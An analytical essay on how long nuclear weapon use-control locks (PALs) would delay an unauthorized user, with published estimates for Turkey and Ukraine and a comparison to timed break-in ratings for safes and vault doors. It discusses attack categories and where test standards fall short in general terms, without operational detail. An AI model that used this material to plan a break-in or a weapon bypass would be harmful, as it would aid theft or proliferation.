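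The order acknowledges that "prevent" implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed". It says new weapons "must" have features that prevent a detonation in an accident, but only "should" have features that prevent deliberate unauthorized use. Another paragraph requires designs to meet both standards, so the difference in wording may not matter much in practice.

A companion order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), treats time and effort separately. It defines use-control measures as those that ensure timely authorized use and also "increase the difficulty of or add to the delay in" unauthorized use, which is close to the distinction between bypass cost and delay time. The order also requires research on technology for finding stolen weapons and measures to help recover them. Those requirements make sense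 if the department expects a lock to hold for a limited time while people search.

Older official sources are vaguer. Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in March 1976 that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation, and repeatedly declined to give technical details. Donald Cotter, who helped develop the first PALs at Sandia and later held a senior defense post, wrote in 1987 that the coded switches had come to use techniques from cryptology. His statement is about picking the lock and doesn't include a time for bypassing it.

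A government list of PAL categories gives code lengths and the weapons that used each type, but no delay times. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection of records on nuclear command, dates the list to 1975. That date is probably too early, since the list's title refers to devices designed by the Department of Energy, which was created in 1977.

Delay times are missing from the declassified records on purpose. In an earlier order, the U.S. Department of Energy (2010) placed use-control information that could significantly help an adversary in two specially restricted categories, open only to people who need it for their work. A delay time would fit that description, because a thief could use it to work out how long they had to stay hidden. The 2010 order also mentions procedures for assessing how effective use control is, which the Energy and Defense Departments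 agreed on in January 1981. The Energy Department still lists these procedures as a reference in 2026, so some official method of rating these devices exists, but it is not public.

Even Stevens's history is incomplete. Stevens wrote a classified version and a shorter one for wider distribution, and included the outcomes of certain contentious events only in the classified one. The Department of Energy then raised the classification of the shorter version, and parts of it were still secret when it was released. The National Security Archive doubts that all of the deletions are sensitive. Because of these omissions, the lack of published bypasses is weak evidence that Sandia's blackhats never found any.

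### Making a bypass ruin the weapon

The idea of ruining a weapon so that an enemy can't use it is older than the PAL. By 1961 American forces had a manual for destroying nuclear weapons if an enemy was about to overrun a site. Stevens later watched troops in Europe practice this and was impressed by their efficiency, but struck by how much damage destroying many weapons at once would do to the surroundings. The method also depended on soldiers being alive, present and willing to act in time, and a surprise seizure by an ally might leave them no chance to do so.

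The kind of tamper response Wiesner wanted would work without the soldiers. After Kennedy's order, the weapons laboratories began work on what they called permissive arming and protection systems, which were to include self-destruction if somebody tried to bypass the lock. The Livermore laboratory did the early work before the Atomic Energy Commission moved it to Sandia in 1963. The projects were complete around 1965, but no weapon program was ready to use them. Sandia shelved the technology until a customer appeared and disbanded the blackhat team. The slow spread of tamper responses therefore seems to have resulted at least as much from a lack of demand as from engineering problems.

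The 1996 Defense Department manual treats tamper responses as an established type of use control. It distinguishes PALs, which delay an attacker, from two features that disable critical parts of the warhead. Someone must activate command disablement, while active protection may detect tampering and disable the parts automatically.

Stevens's definition of command disablement suggests that officials kept delay as a standard rather than requiring bypass to be impossible. It covers ways to make parts of a weapon inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat". On that definition, disablement is a form of delay, which lasts as long as that attacker needs to repair the parts.

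The current research goals combine the two standards. The U.S. Department of Energy requires research to produce options whose "delay or denial capability" at least matches that of existing non-violent disablement systems. The preference for non-violent methods may reflect the kind of damage that worried Stevens, though the department gives no reason in the order. It also requires research into technologies that would make unauthorized use "impossible without their remanufacture". Of the requirements in the public orders, this comes closest to demanding a lock that nobody can bypass, but it is a research goal, while the delay times apply to weapons the department is designing now.

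Officials therefore wanted self-destruction as early as 1962 and were still setting delay times in 2026. The main change was in how they hoped to create the delay. An early PAL delayed an attacker for the time needed to bypass the lock, while a successful tamper response delays them for the time needed to rebuild the weapon.

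## Outside estimates of how long a nuclear lock would hold

The official delay times are secret, so the public estimates come from scholars, journalists and current or former officials. They range from several hours to forever. The estimates are for different locks and different attackers, but much of the spread is probably because most of the people making them knew little about the devices.

### American locks, early and late

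Dan Caldwell, in *Permissive Action Links* (1987), writes that engineers attached the first PALs to a weapon's electrical circuitry, then realized it would be "relatively easy" to wire around them. They buried later devices deep inside the weapon, and some of the newest had a protective skin that would ruin the weapon if anyone broke through it. "Relatively easy" probably means easy for someone who understands the weapon, since the people who noticed the problem were weapons designers.

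The computer scientist Steven Bellovin considers the early devices harder to bypass. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), he calls a bypass possible but difficult, and notes that some devices carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. The two views are compatible if having the manual accounted for most of the difference in difficulty. A thief without it would have had to work out what each part did, while a trained crew might already have known. Stevens warned in 1961 that the manuals were too informative.

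Peter Stein and Peter Feaver make a much stronger claim for the later locks in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987). They report a belief that someone with a weapon fitted with a category D or F device, a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. If so, the locks had met the last of Wiesner's four objectives, the one he thought needed further development. But their phrase "it is currently believed" does not identify who believed it. They also write that the laboratories had demonstrated by 1964 that a weapon could disable itself when someone interfered with its PAL. That does not show that no laboratory could ever prevent it from doing so. Even if nobody could bypass the lock, the rebuilding ceiling would still apply to a national laboratory.

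Caldwell and Peter Zimmerman, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War with Permissive Action Links* (1989), quote an unnamed weapons designer who said that bypassing a PAL "should be" as complex as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The comparison conveys difficulty but doesn't estimate how long a bypass would take, and "should be" sounds more like a design goal than a test result.

Bellovin concludes that bypassing the newest device, category F, does not appear possible. He has never held a security clearance and relied on published work and declassified papers, so he is probably summarizing what Stein, Feaver and others had written. His only estimate in hours comes from a web page where he speculates about a possible design. He guesses that an attacker would need at least several hours to work out its circuitry, and adds that no authoritative source describes such a design.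 The estimate therefore covers only one stage of an attack on a device that may never have existed. An attacker who had already worked out the circuitry might not have to repeat that stage on a second weapon of the same design.

### The bombs in Turkey

On July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. The United States was keeping about 50 B61 bombs in underground vaults at Incirlik, a Turkish air base that the plotters had used as an operational center. The authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, and the base went without outside electricity for about a week.

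The Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016) quotes two nearly opposite assessments of the electronic locks on nuclear bombs. Wesley Clark, a retired general who commanded NATO's forces in the late 1990s, said the locks would make a captured bomb as useless as "a block of concrete". Robert Peurifoy, a retired Sandia engineer, said they might only delay a terrorist: "It might not be overnight but it won't be too long."

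Clark's comparison can't be literally true, because a block of concrete contains no nuclear material. Peurifoy was closer to the engineering. The newspaper credits him with designing the first use controls on weapons in Europe, but Stevens credits Wilkes with the coded switch, so Peurifoy was probably one of several people involved. He had retired, though, and the bombs at Incirlik had modernized locks, so he may have known exactly how long the old locks would hold but much less about the new ones.

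Two months later The Japan Times (2016) published a commentary that used Peurifoy's remark to dispute the nuclear powers' assurances about their arsenals. Peurifoy was the only engineer either newspaper cited.

Rofer (2016), in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*, gave a longer estimate, writing that thieves who got a bomb off the base could "perhaps" defeat its lock within weeks or months. She doubted they would have the chance, because determined, well-equipped forces would be hunting them.

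Rofer worked at Los Alamos for 35 years, but the programs she directed there dealt with environmental cleanup and plutonium storage. She claims no special knowledge of Incirlik and cites Bellovin's speculation about how PALs work. Her estimate of "weeks or months" is therefore an informed guess that relies partly on his. It also applies only to fugitives. She set aside the possibility that forces loyal to the Turkish government would seize the bombs, partly because the relevant information is secret. A government would have had its own workshops and would not have needed to hide from the police.

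The Congressional Research Service found that most experts considered the bombs generally secure from unauthorized use, while the Los Angeles Times described experts as "sharply divided" about the locks. Both may be right, since the research service also considered the guards, the vaults and the difficulty of moving a heavy, 12-foot bomb, which could protect a bomb even if its lock were weak.

DW's *Removing nukes from Turkey* (2016) quotes the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, as calling it "an unanswerable question" whether the United States could have kept control of the bombs through a long civil conflict. Even a good estimate of the delay time would not have settled that question.

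Bellovin mentions an apparent earlier standoff in the region, in 1974, between the army and air force of either Greece or Turkey over who would hold American weapons. He doesn't mention anyone trying to bypass a lock.

### The Soviet weapons in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory. The short-range ones had gone to Russia by May 1992. That left some 1,900 warheads for long-range weapons, 176 missiles and 44 bombers, according to Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025), in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*. Russia kept the launch codes, so people began to estimate how long it would take Ukraine to be able to launch the weapons without them.

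Around the end of 1992, Time reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to decipher the codes in six months to a year. They thought Ukraine was especially interested in its 500 cruise missiles and its nuclear bombs. In May 1993 Sergei Stepashin, who chaired the Russian parliament's defense committee, said defense ministry experts thought Ukraine could retarget its missiles in eight months to a year. The next month an unnamed American intelligence analyst said Ukraine would be able to launch them within months. Time's 1993 article *Arms Control* put Ukraine 12 to 18 months away from cracking the codes, without naming a source.

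Blair (1993), a former Minuteman officer who had become a scholar of nuclear command, thought in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* that Ukraine might be able to bypass the Russian locks "rapidly" if it seized the missiles intact. The only major task left would be programming new targets, and the whole effort might take several months. His estimate assumed that Russia would not interfere, but Russian officials were hinting to Washington that they might attack to stop the work. In that case, Russia's response time would have been the time it took to notice the work and decide to go to war.

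These figures are for different tasks. The officers and Time were describing picking the lock, while Blair was describing a bypass. Stepashin's figure was for retargeting, which alone would not have let Ukraine fire anything.

Later writers have tended to merge the figures. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, give a range of 6 to 18 months, citing two works from 1993. Their range runs from the officers' lower figure to *Time*'s upper one, so it may partly reflect the same claims. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) attributes the figure of 12 to 18 months to "Western analysts". By then the figure was 30 years old, and still no one had published a calculation to support it.

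Ukraine would have been an unusually well-prepared attacker. Monolit, a company in Kharkiv, had made important hardware for controlling Soviet missiles, including devices that blocked unauthorized access, and Khartron, also in Kharkiv, had built missile guidance systems. Ukraine was therefore more like John Kane, the Sandia engineer who picked his own laboratory's prototype lock, than like the outside codebreakers who failed. With 176 missiles, it could also have spread the cost of developing an attack over many weapons and accepted the loss of a few.

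Khartron's director, Yakiv Aizenberg, told Ukraine's leaders in April 1992 that they could not add their own "blocking button" to the command system without Russia's agreement. In July 1993 he said that Ukraine could develop its own way to launch the missiles. He may have changed his mind, but both statements could be true if replacing the Russian system was easier than modifying it. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, Blair also thought it would be easiest for Ukraine to build its own guidance and blocking devices for the 46 SS-24 missiles, which a Ukrainian factory had produced. An estimate of how long that work would take mostly reflects how fast Ukrainian industry could build electronics, rather than how long the Russian locks would resist an attack.

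Blair had an even lower opinion of the cruise missile locks, which he called "just gimmicks designed to buy time". But Russia had apparently removed guidance components from these missiles, so unlocking them would not have made them ready to use.

In the 2025 forum by Pifer and colleagues, Polina Sinovets infers that the short-range weapons in Ukraine probably had no coded locks (PALs), or that Russian officials couldn't be sure they did. Sinovets cites General Evgenii Maslin, who ran the Russian directorate in charge of warheads, as saying that Russia's forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. Either possibility, Sinovets suggests, would explain why Russian officials hurried to remove the weapons. When Ukraine suspended the transfers in early 1992, they threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they were.

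Ukraine would also have needed more than control of the weapons. The SS-24s could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometers, which ruled out targets in European Russia. The older SS-19s could reach Moscow, but they used toxic fuel and were due to wear out in 1998. In 1993 Ukraine's space agency studied building a control and guidance system for the SS-24s, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory, and the agency's former director later recalled an estimate of $3 billion. Ukraine's foreign ministry expected reprocessing the material from expired warheads to cost another $400–500 million a year.

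The Kyiv Independent reports a 1990s estimate that Ukraine could have restored its nuclear potential in five to seven years. This is compatible with the estimates in months, because a government that wants to threaten its neighbor next year may need only the existing weapons, while a lasting arsenal also requires the ability to replace them.

### Whether Ukraine tried

Some sources claim that Ukraine tried to defeat the locks. Sinovets and Budjeryn write that the Russian military and the CIA allegedly detected attempts to interfere with the command system in early and mid-1993. They add that these reports are hard to corroborate or to distinguish from Russian efforts to raise the alarm and push Ukraine into disarming. In August 1993, a newspaper interview quoted Ukraine's first deputy defense minister, Ivan Bizhan, as saying that Ukraine had almost broken the launch codes. Two days later,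 the ministry denied that he had said it.

Ukraine's leaders from that time have consistently denied trying to take independent control of the weapons. President Leonid Kravchuk and Yuriy Kostenko, who led the opponents of quick disarmament in parliament, both said they never seriously considered it. General Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of the general staff, said nobody ever asked his staff to work out how to do it. They had reasons to deny an attempt, which would have risked sanctions or a Russian attack. But Ukraine also had a reason to let others believe it might succeed, because it was bargaining for money and security guarantees.

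Historians still differ slightly over whether Ukraine sought control of the weapons. In the 2025 forum, Robin Möser writes that the Ukrainians never had operational control of them, "nor did they attempt to acquire it". In the same forum, Sinovets cites a 2016 interview with Kravchuk and writes that he was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent. Both may be right, since Kravchuk could have been interested in a deterrent without Ukraine trying to defeat the locks.

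Mariana Budjeryn wrote in a 2022 book that Moscow still controlled Ukraine's central warhead stores after independence, but in the forum she accepted that the stores came under Ukrainian command in 1992. Ukraine therefore had physical custody of warheads for about four years without being able to use them.

The longest of the 1993 estimates, 18 months, ran out by mid-1995. The last strategic warheads left Ukraine in June 1996, and Ukraine had not taken control of any. This is good evidence for the locks only if Ukraine was trying to defeat them all that time, and its leaders say it was not.

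### Comparing the estimates

| Device and era | Assumed attacker | Stated time or difficulty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American PALs, 1960s | Not specified | "Relatively easy" to wire around | Caldwell, on what weapons designers realized |
| American PALs, as of 1989 | Not specified | Like removing tonsils from the wrong end | Unnamed designer, quoted by Caldwell and Zimmerman |
| Categories D and F, as of 1987 | National laboratory with the drawings | No detonation without the code | Belief reported by Stein and Feaver |
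| Imagined design | Not specified | At least several hours for one stage | Guess by Bellovin, who has never held a clearance |
| B61 bombs in Turkey, 2016 | Someone who captures one | Useless, like concrete | Clark, former NATO commander |
| B61 bombs in Turkey, 2016 | Terrorist | Perhaps not overnight, but not "too long" | Peurifoy, retired Sandia engineer |
| B61 bombs in Turkey, 2016 | Thieves on the run | Perhaps weeks or months | Rofer, formerly of Los Alamos |
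| Soviet missiles in Ukraine, 1993 | Ukraine, with no Russian interference | Several months, including new targets | Blair |
| Soviet weapons in Ukraine, 1992 | Ukraine | Six months to a year to decipher the codes | Russian officers, reported by Time |
| Soviet missiles in Ukraine, 1993 | Ukraine | Eight months to a year to retarget | Russian defense experts, according to Stepashin |
| Soviet missiles in Ukraine, 1993 | Ukraine | 12 to 18 months to crack the codes | Time, with no source named |

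The hardest estimates to reconcile are Stein and Feaver's, that a national laboratory would never bypass the lock, and Peurifoy's, that a terrorist would do so before long. A terrorist would surely have less skill and equipment than a national laboratory, so the difference in attackers can't explain the disagreement. The estimates may be about different weapons, if Peurifoy was thinking mainly of the locks he had worked on.

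They may also have had different goals in mind. A method that gives a weapon its full designed yield also gives it some yield, so the time to get any nuclear explosion can't be longer than the time to get the designed one:

T(any yield) ≤ T(full yield).

Stein and Feaver were writing about detonating the weapon itself. Peurifoy warned of "a mushroom cloud", which could also come from a cruder explosion or from a new device made with the stolen material. If he meant either of those, he could be right about the danger even if Stein and Feaver were right about the lock. The short newspaper quotation doesn't show whether he did.

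Peurifoy and the unnamed designer, who worked on American nuclear weapons, were in the best position to know how long the locks on them would hold, but neither gave a figure. Each offered only a vague phrase or a joke, probably because secrecy rules left them little choice. The estimates in hours, weeks and months come from Bellovin and Rofer, who had no inside knowledge of the locks. Averaging these estimates would be pointless, and one given in hours is no more reliable for being more precise.

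The Russian officers are an exception because their own side controlled the locks. Their estimate might have been the best if they had wanted only to inform people, but they also wanted Ukraine to give up the weapons, and a short estimate made that seem more urgent.

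## Timed break-in tests for safes, vault doors and locks

Laboratories now rate safes and locks by breaking into samples against a clock, and these ratings are probably the best public example of a measured delay time. British locksmiths used to call their best locks unpickable, until an American visitor opened two of the most famous in the summer of 1851. The trade slowly moved toward the more modest claim that a lock or safe would hold for a certain time. Stein and Feaver's report that even a national laboratory could not defeat the newest PALs resembles the locksmiths' earlier claim.

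### The 1851 lock contests

Bramah & Co. kept a lock in its London shop window for decades and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to pick it. Chubb & Son's "detector" lock was nearly as famous. Cabinet magazine (2006) reprints an 1851 press report whose author recalled thinking both companies' locks were "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar".

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London that year to represent Day & Newell, an American lock maker, at the Great Exhibition. In July he opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, puts the time at under 30 minutes. The witnesses wrote in their letter that he took 25 minutes, and another seven to lock it again. He then opened the Bramah lock in 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

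The 51 hours apply only to Hobbs under very generous conditions. Churchill describes how Hobbs had the lock to himself and left an instrument in the keyhole for the whole 16 days. A burglar would have had to take everything away each morning and perhaps start again the next night. The lock was also out of date. It lacked at least three of Bramah's recent improvements, according to the safe maker George Price in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*. The firm then fitted them and put the lock back on display with a new challenge.

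The Linda Hall Library, an American science library, argues that a lock that takes 51 hours to pick is still very strong, though its account puts the two feats in the wrong order. The argument seems right for a shopkeeper, because a shop closed from Saturday evening to Monday morning would be empty for only about 36 hours, less time than Hobbs needed.

In other contests, nobody opened the lock. A challenger named Garbutt gave up on Day & Newell's own bank lock after 30 days, and in 1854 Hobbs failed to open a lock by Edwin Cotterill within a 24-hour limit. Cotterill still cited that failure eight years later as proof that the lock was secure. Like the codebreakers' two weeks with the PAL prototype, the trial showed only that one attacker needed more time than he had. In 1859 Hobbs claimed to have picked another of Cotterill's locks in private, and Cotterill replied that it was a poor specimen.

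Most of the contests allowed picking but not force, even though burglars seldom picked locks. Churchill reports that Price looked into 36 recent safe-breakings in the 1860s and found that thieves had picked the lock in only two. In 1865 a gang robbed a jeweler's shop on Cornhill, in the City of London, by forcing open the safe door, which bypassed the lock. Churchill thinks the contests may have made such robberies easier by keeping manufacturers' attention on locks rather than on the safes around them.

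After the Cornhill burglary, the *Standard*, a London newspaper, wrote that picking the best locks took longer than a burglar could "dare to reckon upon", but that safe makers still had much to learn. By then the newspaper was judging locks by delay and treating forced entry as a separate problem. Hobbs had already argued that makers should keep testing their products in public to check that these could still frustrate the burglars of the day. Modern testing laboratories work on much the same principle, but usually in private.

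### How a laboratory times a break-in

EN 1143-1, the European standard for safes, strongrooms and the safes inside cash machines, is one of the fullest public descriptions of a timed test. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reprints the 2012 edition in full. iTeh Standards' *EN 1143-1:2012* (2012) also lists a 2019 edition, so some of the details below may have changed.

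The manufacturer sends the laboratory a sample and detailed drawings. The drawings show cross-sections of the safe, the locks and bolts, any devices that jam the bolts during an attack, and where the strongest protective material is. The testers therefore start with more knowledge of the safe than almost any burglar would have.

The team consists of a leader who plans the attack, a timekeeper, and operatives who use the tools. No more than two people may work on the safe at once. The team can try exploratory attacks first, then chooses the tools and point of attack it expects to give the safe its lowest score. It may not pick or manipulate the lock, which has a separate standard.

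The clock starts when a tool touches the safe and stops when contact ends. It keeps running while the team frees a stuck tool, but stops while they remove debris, inspect their progress or wait for smoke to clear.

The tests use two definitions of entry. For partial access, the team has to make a hole big enough for a test block 15 cm long, the round version of which is 12.5 cm across. For complete access, the team has to either make a hole big enough for a block whose round version is 35 cm across or open the door at least 30 cm wide over most of its height. A thief could empty a safe of jewelry through the smaller hole, but might need the larger one for gold bars or boxes of documents.

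A free-standing safe needs at least one attempt at each kind of entry, with more if some part of it looks weaker than the rest. The leader can abandon an attempt that has already scored worse, from the attacker's side, than an earlier one, and it still counts. A grade can therefore rest on just two attempts, which is no better than the small samples that Rivera and colleagues complained about at Sandia. If *n* attempts at the same kind of entry give scores V₁ to Vₙ, the safe's score is the lowest of them:

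V = min(V₁, …, Vₙ).

More attempts can lower this figure but never raise it, so a safe tested only twice probably looks somewhat stronger than it is.

### Resistance units

The European score is not simply a time. The testers multiply the time by a weighting for the tools and add a fixed charge:

V = w × t + b.

Here *t* is the total tool time in minutes, *w* is the highest weighting among the tools used, and *b* is the sum of the tools' basic values, which are fixed for each tool. The result is in resistance units. The weighting reflects noise, smoke and anything else that might give the burglars away. It ranges from 5 units a minute for the lightest category of tools to 35 for the heaviest, which testers may use only on strongrooms. The basic value reflects how hard a tool is to get, carry to the site and learn to use well. In effect, the formula combines delay time with part of the bypass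 cost and the chance of detection.

Suppose a team attacks a safe with a hammer drill that has a weighting of 10 and a fixed charge of 25. They make the smaller hole in 6 minutes and, in a separate attempt, the larger one in 11. Ignoring the few units that drill bits would add, the scores are

partial access: 10 × 6 + 25 = 85 units,

complete access: 10 × 11 + 25 = 135 units.

Grade III requires 80 and 120 units, while grade IV requires 120 and 180, so this safe is grade III.

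Now suppose the team can also make the smaller hole with small hand tools, which have a weighting of 5 and no fixed charge. This attack is quieter and easier to prepare than drilling. It takes 14 minutes, more than twice as long, but scores only 70 units, so the safe drops to grade II.

Two safes of the same grade can therefore give guards very different amounts of time. Solving the formula for tool time gives the minimum that each grade guarantees for partial access.

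| Grade | Units required for partial access | Least time with small hand tools | Least time with the hammer drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 6 minutes | 30 seconds |
| III | 80 | 16 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| V | 180 | 36 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| X | 900 | 3 hours | 87.5 minutes |

The highest grade is X for safes and XIII for strongrooms. Someone planning a guard force would want the times in the last two columns. A reader can't tell from the grade alone which tools produced the lowest score.

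The formula also applies the highest weighting to the whole attack. Ten minutes with hand tools followed by one minute with the drill scores 10 × 11 + 25 = 135 units. Scoring the two stages separately would give only 85. The higher figure makes sense if the drill might attract attention at any time, but a burglar who makes noise only in the last minute gives the guards only that minute to react. Resistance units probably make a safe look too strong against such an attack.

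Insurers use the grades to decide how much money they will cover. In a table of British insurance values in the Malaysian edition, the limit for a grade VI safe is about 24 times that for a grade 0 safe, although grade VI requires only nine times as many units for partial access. Insurers seem to believe either that the higher grades deter burglars more than in proportion to their scores, or that the places that buy them have better alarms and guards.

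### American ratings for safes, vaults and locks

In the United States, the testing company UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories) includes the working time in the name of each rating. UL's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), known as UL 687, uses TL for an attack with tools, TRTL for torches and tools, and TXTL for torches, explosives and tools. The number after the letters is the working time in minutes, and "X6" means the testers may attack the body as well as the door. The standards retailer Standards.ie lists these classes.

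| Class | Attack | Minutes | Where the testers attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15, TL-30 | Tools | 15 or 30 | Door and front |
| TRTL-30 | Torches and tools | 30 | Door and front |
| TL-15X6, TL-30X6 | Tools | 15 or 30 | Door and body |
| TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 | Torches and tools | 15, 30 or 60 | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | Torches, explosives and tools | 60 | Door and body |

A TL-30 rating therefore does not mean that the back of the safe would resist attack for 30 minutes. This matters a great deal if the safe stands in the middle of a room, though it may not if the safe is in a concrete alcove.

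American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes a team of two testers, as in Europe. To defeat a TL-15 or TL-30 safe, they have to open the door or make a hole of six square inches, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. The European hole is about three times as large, so on this point the American test is harder for a safe to pass. But the American test produces less information, because a TL-30 rating shows that a safe lasted 30 minutes, not whether it would have lasted 31 minutes or three hours. The European testers try to keep going until they get in, unless the attempt can no longer produce useful information.

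Vault doors have their own standard, UL 608, whose classes M, 1, 2 and 3 stand for break-in times of 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. The vendor Lasting Safe reproduces these times from a companion standard for ventilators that fit into such doors. The Malaysian edition of the European standard notes that international banks commonly use class 2 for rooms that hold cash.

UL 768, the standard for combination locks, covers picking but not force. Its eighth edition is Underwriters Laboratories' *Combination Locks* (2006), with revisions up to 2018. Lockwiki's *UL 768* describes Group 2 locks as moderately resistant to unauthorized opening and Group 1 locks as highly resistant. Group 1R locks also resist attack with radiation. These labels are less informative than a time. NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, states that mechanical locks built to the Group 1 requirements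 resist manipulation by hand for 20 person-hours.

UL allows a Group 2, Group 1 or Group 1R lock on a TL-15 safe, so a door rated for 15 minutes may have a lock rated for 20 hours. The better lock helps against someone who wants to get in without leaving damage, but it doesn't slow down a burglar with a drill, who will attack the door.

### One door with three delay times

The US government goes further and gives a single door a separate time for each kind of entry. The General Services Administration buys equipment for federal agencies, including doors for vaults that hold secret documents. Its *Door, Vault, Security* (2000) rates the Class 5-V door as follows.

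| Kind of entry | Evidence it leaves | Tools the testers may use | Rated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surreptitious | None that a user or a qualified inspector would detect | Any, up to 70 kg in total | 20 person-hours |
| Covert | Damage that the intruder can hide from users but not from a qualified inspector | Drills, small heating devices and other tools that fit in two cases, up to 70 kg | 30 person-minutes |
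| Forced | Damage that anyone using the door would notice | Tools without power | 10 person-minutes |

The door has to last 120 times as long against surreptitious entry as against forced entry. This makes sense when the door protects secrets. If a spy breaks it down, the owner will soon know and can change the codes or cancel the plans inside, but if the spy photographs everything and leaves no trace, the owner may rely on those plans for years. Covert entry is in between, because the owner finds out only if an expert inspects the door.

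The three times also correspond to how soon someone might interrupt the attack. If there is an alarm, forced entry is likely to bring guards within minutes. Someone working silently on the lock might have until the staff return in the morning, so the door has to resist this kind of attack for most of a day to be of much use.

The same agency's armory door, Class 5-A, is rated against covert and forced entry but not surreptitious entry. The specification gives no reason, but the owner of an armory would presumably notice missing rifles even if the door showed no sign of entry.

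With the same tools, the times would have to fall in this order:

T(forced) ≤ T(covert) ≤ T(surreptitious).

An intruder who doesn't care about leaving traces can use any method, including those that leave none. But testers may use power drills for covert entry and only unpowered tools for forced entry. None of the three tests covers a burglar who cuts a hole in the door with a power saw, and who might get in faster than any of the ratings suggest.

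Because the ratings are in person-minutes and person-hours, two people working together can use up 10 person-minutes in five minutes, and guards who need eight minutes to arrive could be too late. Twenty person-hours against surreptitious entry might mean only ten hours for two people, which is less than a long winter night, though two people probably can't both work on one combination dial. NAVFAC's table of door classes lists the same ratings simply as "minutes" and "hours", which is easy to misread.

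The General Services Administration's 1973 label, *Class 5 Security Vault Door*, gives 30 person-minutes against surreptitious entry, 10 against forced entry, and 20 person-hours each against manipulation of the lock and radiological attack. By 2000, the rating for "surreptitious" entry was 40 times higher, probably because the agency had renamed the 30-minute category "covert" and grouped manipulation and radiological attack under "surreptitious". The times themselves hardly changed, and the door may not have improved at all.

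The label also certifies only the door, not the vault walls. The General Services Administration's *Modular Vault Systems* requires walls made of standard panels to withstand an attack with tools for at least 15 minutes. A burglar can attack either the wall or the door, but it is hard to tell from the two ratings which is weaker, because the tests use different tools and the door's rating is in person-minutes.

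### How far the ratings can be trusted

These tests are much more repeatable than anything in the public record on nuclear locks. Two laboratories can use the same tools, team size, test block and clock rules, but their results may still differ because so much depends on the testers. The introduction to the European standard says that the repeatability of its manual tests depends on the team's skill, and that machine tests are under development. It also recommends that laboratories take part in joint tests and exchange experience.

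Outsiders cannot check the American government's tests in the same way. The General Services Administration requires its testers to work repeatably, but it does not let manufacturers watch and discloses special techniques only to those who need to know them. This secrecy is understandable, since a full account of a successful test would show burglars how to break in, but it means that buyers have to trust the times.

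UL and the government also time their tests differently. Dean Safe's *Truth about TL ratings commercial security safes* explains that UL's clock stops while the testers replace a broken drill bit. The government's clock starts when the testers pick up their equipment to approach the door and keeps running while they change or repair tools, stopping only for safety precautions and rest. If an attack took 12 minutes of cutting, 4 minutes of changing tools and 2 minutes of rest, UL would record 12 minutes and the government 16, but guards would have 18 minutes to arrive. UL's method understates the delay, which is safer than overstating it.

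None of these test times includes time spent working out the attack. The General Services Administration gives its testers "sufficient time and opportunity" to study the door and develop methods before it starts timing. The rating therefore measures the effort of attacking one more door, which is part of *c* in the earlier formula, and leaves out the development cost *F*. A gang that has never seen the model would need much longer than the rated time, but one that has already opened nine of them might match the testers. Hobbs probably spent a good deal of his 51 hours working out his method, so a second Bramah lock might have taken him far less time.

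Leaving out *F* is sensible for a product on open sale, but it makes the ratings a poor guide to a device like a PAL.

The assumed attackers are skilled and work two at a time, with tools they can carry in and mostly buy in shops. The European rules include a category for specially made tools, but limit their size and power, and forbid the testers to modify other tools. These assumptions describe professional burglars reasonably well, but not a government that can design a machine for one particular door or spend a year working on the door in a workshop.

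The European standard requires a free-standing safe that weighs less than 1,000 kg to have a hole through which the owner can bolt it down. The fastening must withstand a pull of 50 kilonewtons, about the weight of five tonnes, for the lower grades and 100 kilonewtons from grade IV up. Without it, two burglars with a van could take a light safe away and work on it for as long as they liked, so its rating in minutes would hardly matter.

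### When a new technique breaks a rating

A tool rating gives little information about resistance to tools that nobody was using when the committee wrote it. In the late 1850s, according to Churchill, a series of safe-breakings with drills alarmed British buyers, and manufacturers rushed to show publicly that their new designs could resist drilling. The Cornhill gang then got in with wedges, though each defense had been reasonable against the methods burglars used a few years earlier.

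Radiological attack had a similar effect on combination locks. A US military handbook, reposted by Integrated Publishing, lists locks with Group 1 wheels that agencies are not to use on security containers because such an attack is possible. The locks still resisted hours of skilled manipulation by hand, but this resistance gave no protection against a radiological attack. UL's separate Group 1R rating lets buyers choose a lock that resists both kinds of attack.

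The 2012 revision of the European standard added an optional gas-explosion test for cash-machine safes of grades II to VIII, most likely because thieves were using gas on real machines. The laboratory sets off the explosion and then measures how much resistance is left. A grade III safe must normally score 80 units for partial access, but only 6 after the explosion. With small hand tools, 6 units is 72 seconds, so a safe that passes may delay thieves only about that long after the explosion.

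The same revision made a related test for solid explosives stricter by basing it on partial access instead of complete access. Thieves can take banknotes through a hole less than 35 cm wide. An optional test also covers core drills, powerful machines that cut out a cylinder of material. It requires 1,000 units for a safe of grade IV or above, compared with 120 for ordinary partial access at grade IV. Because these tests are optional, two safes with the same grade can differ greatly in how well they resist gas, explosives or a core drill.

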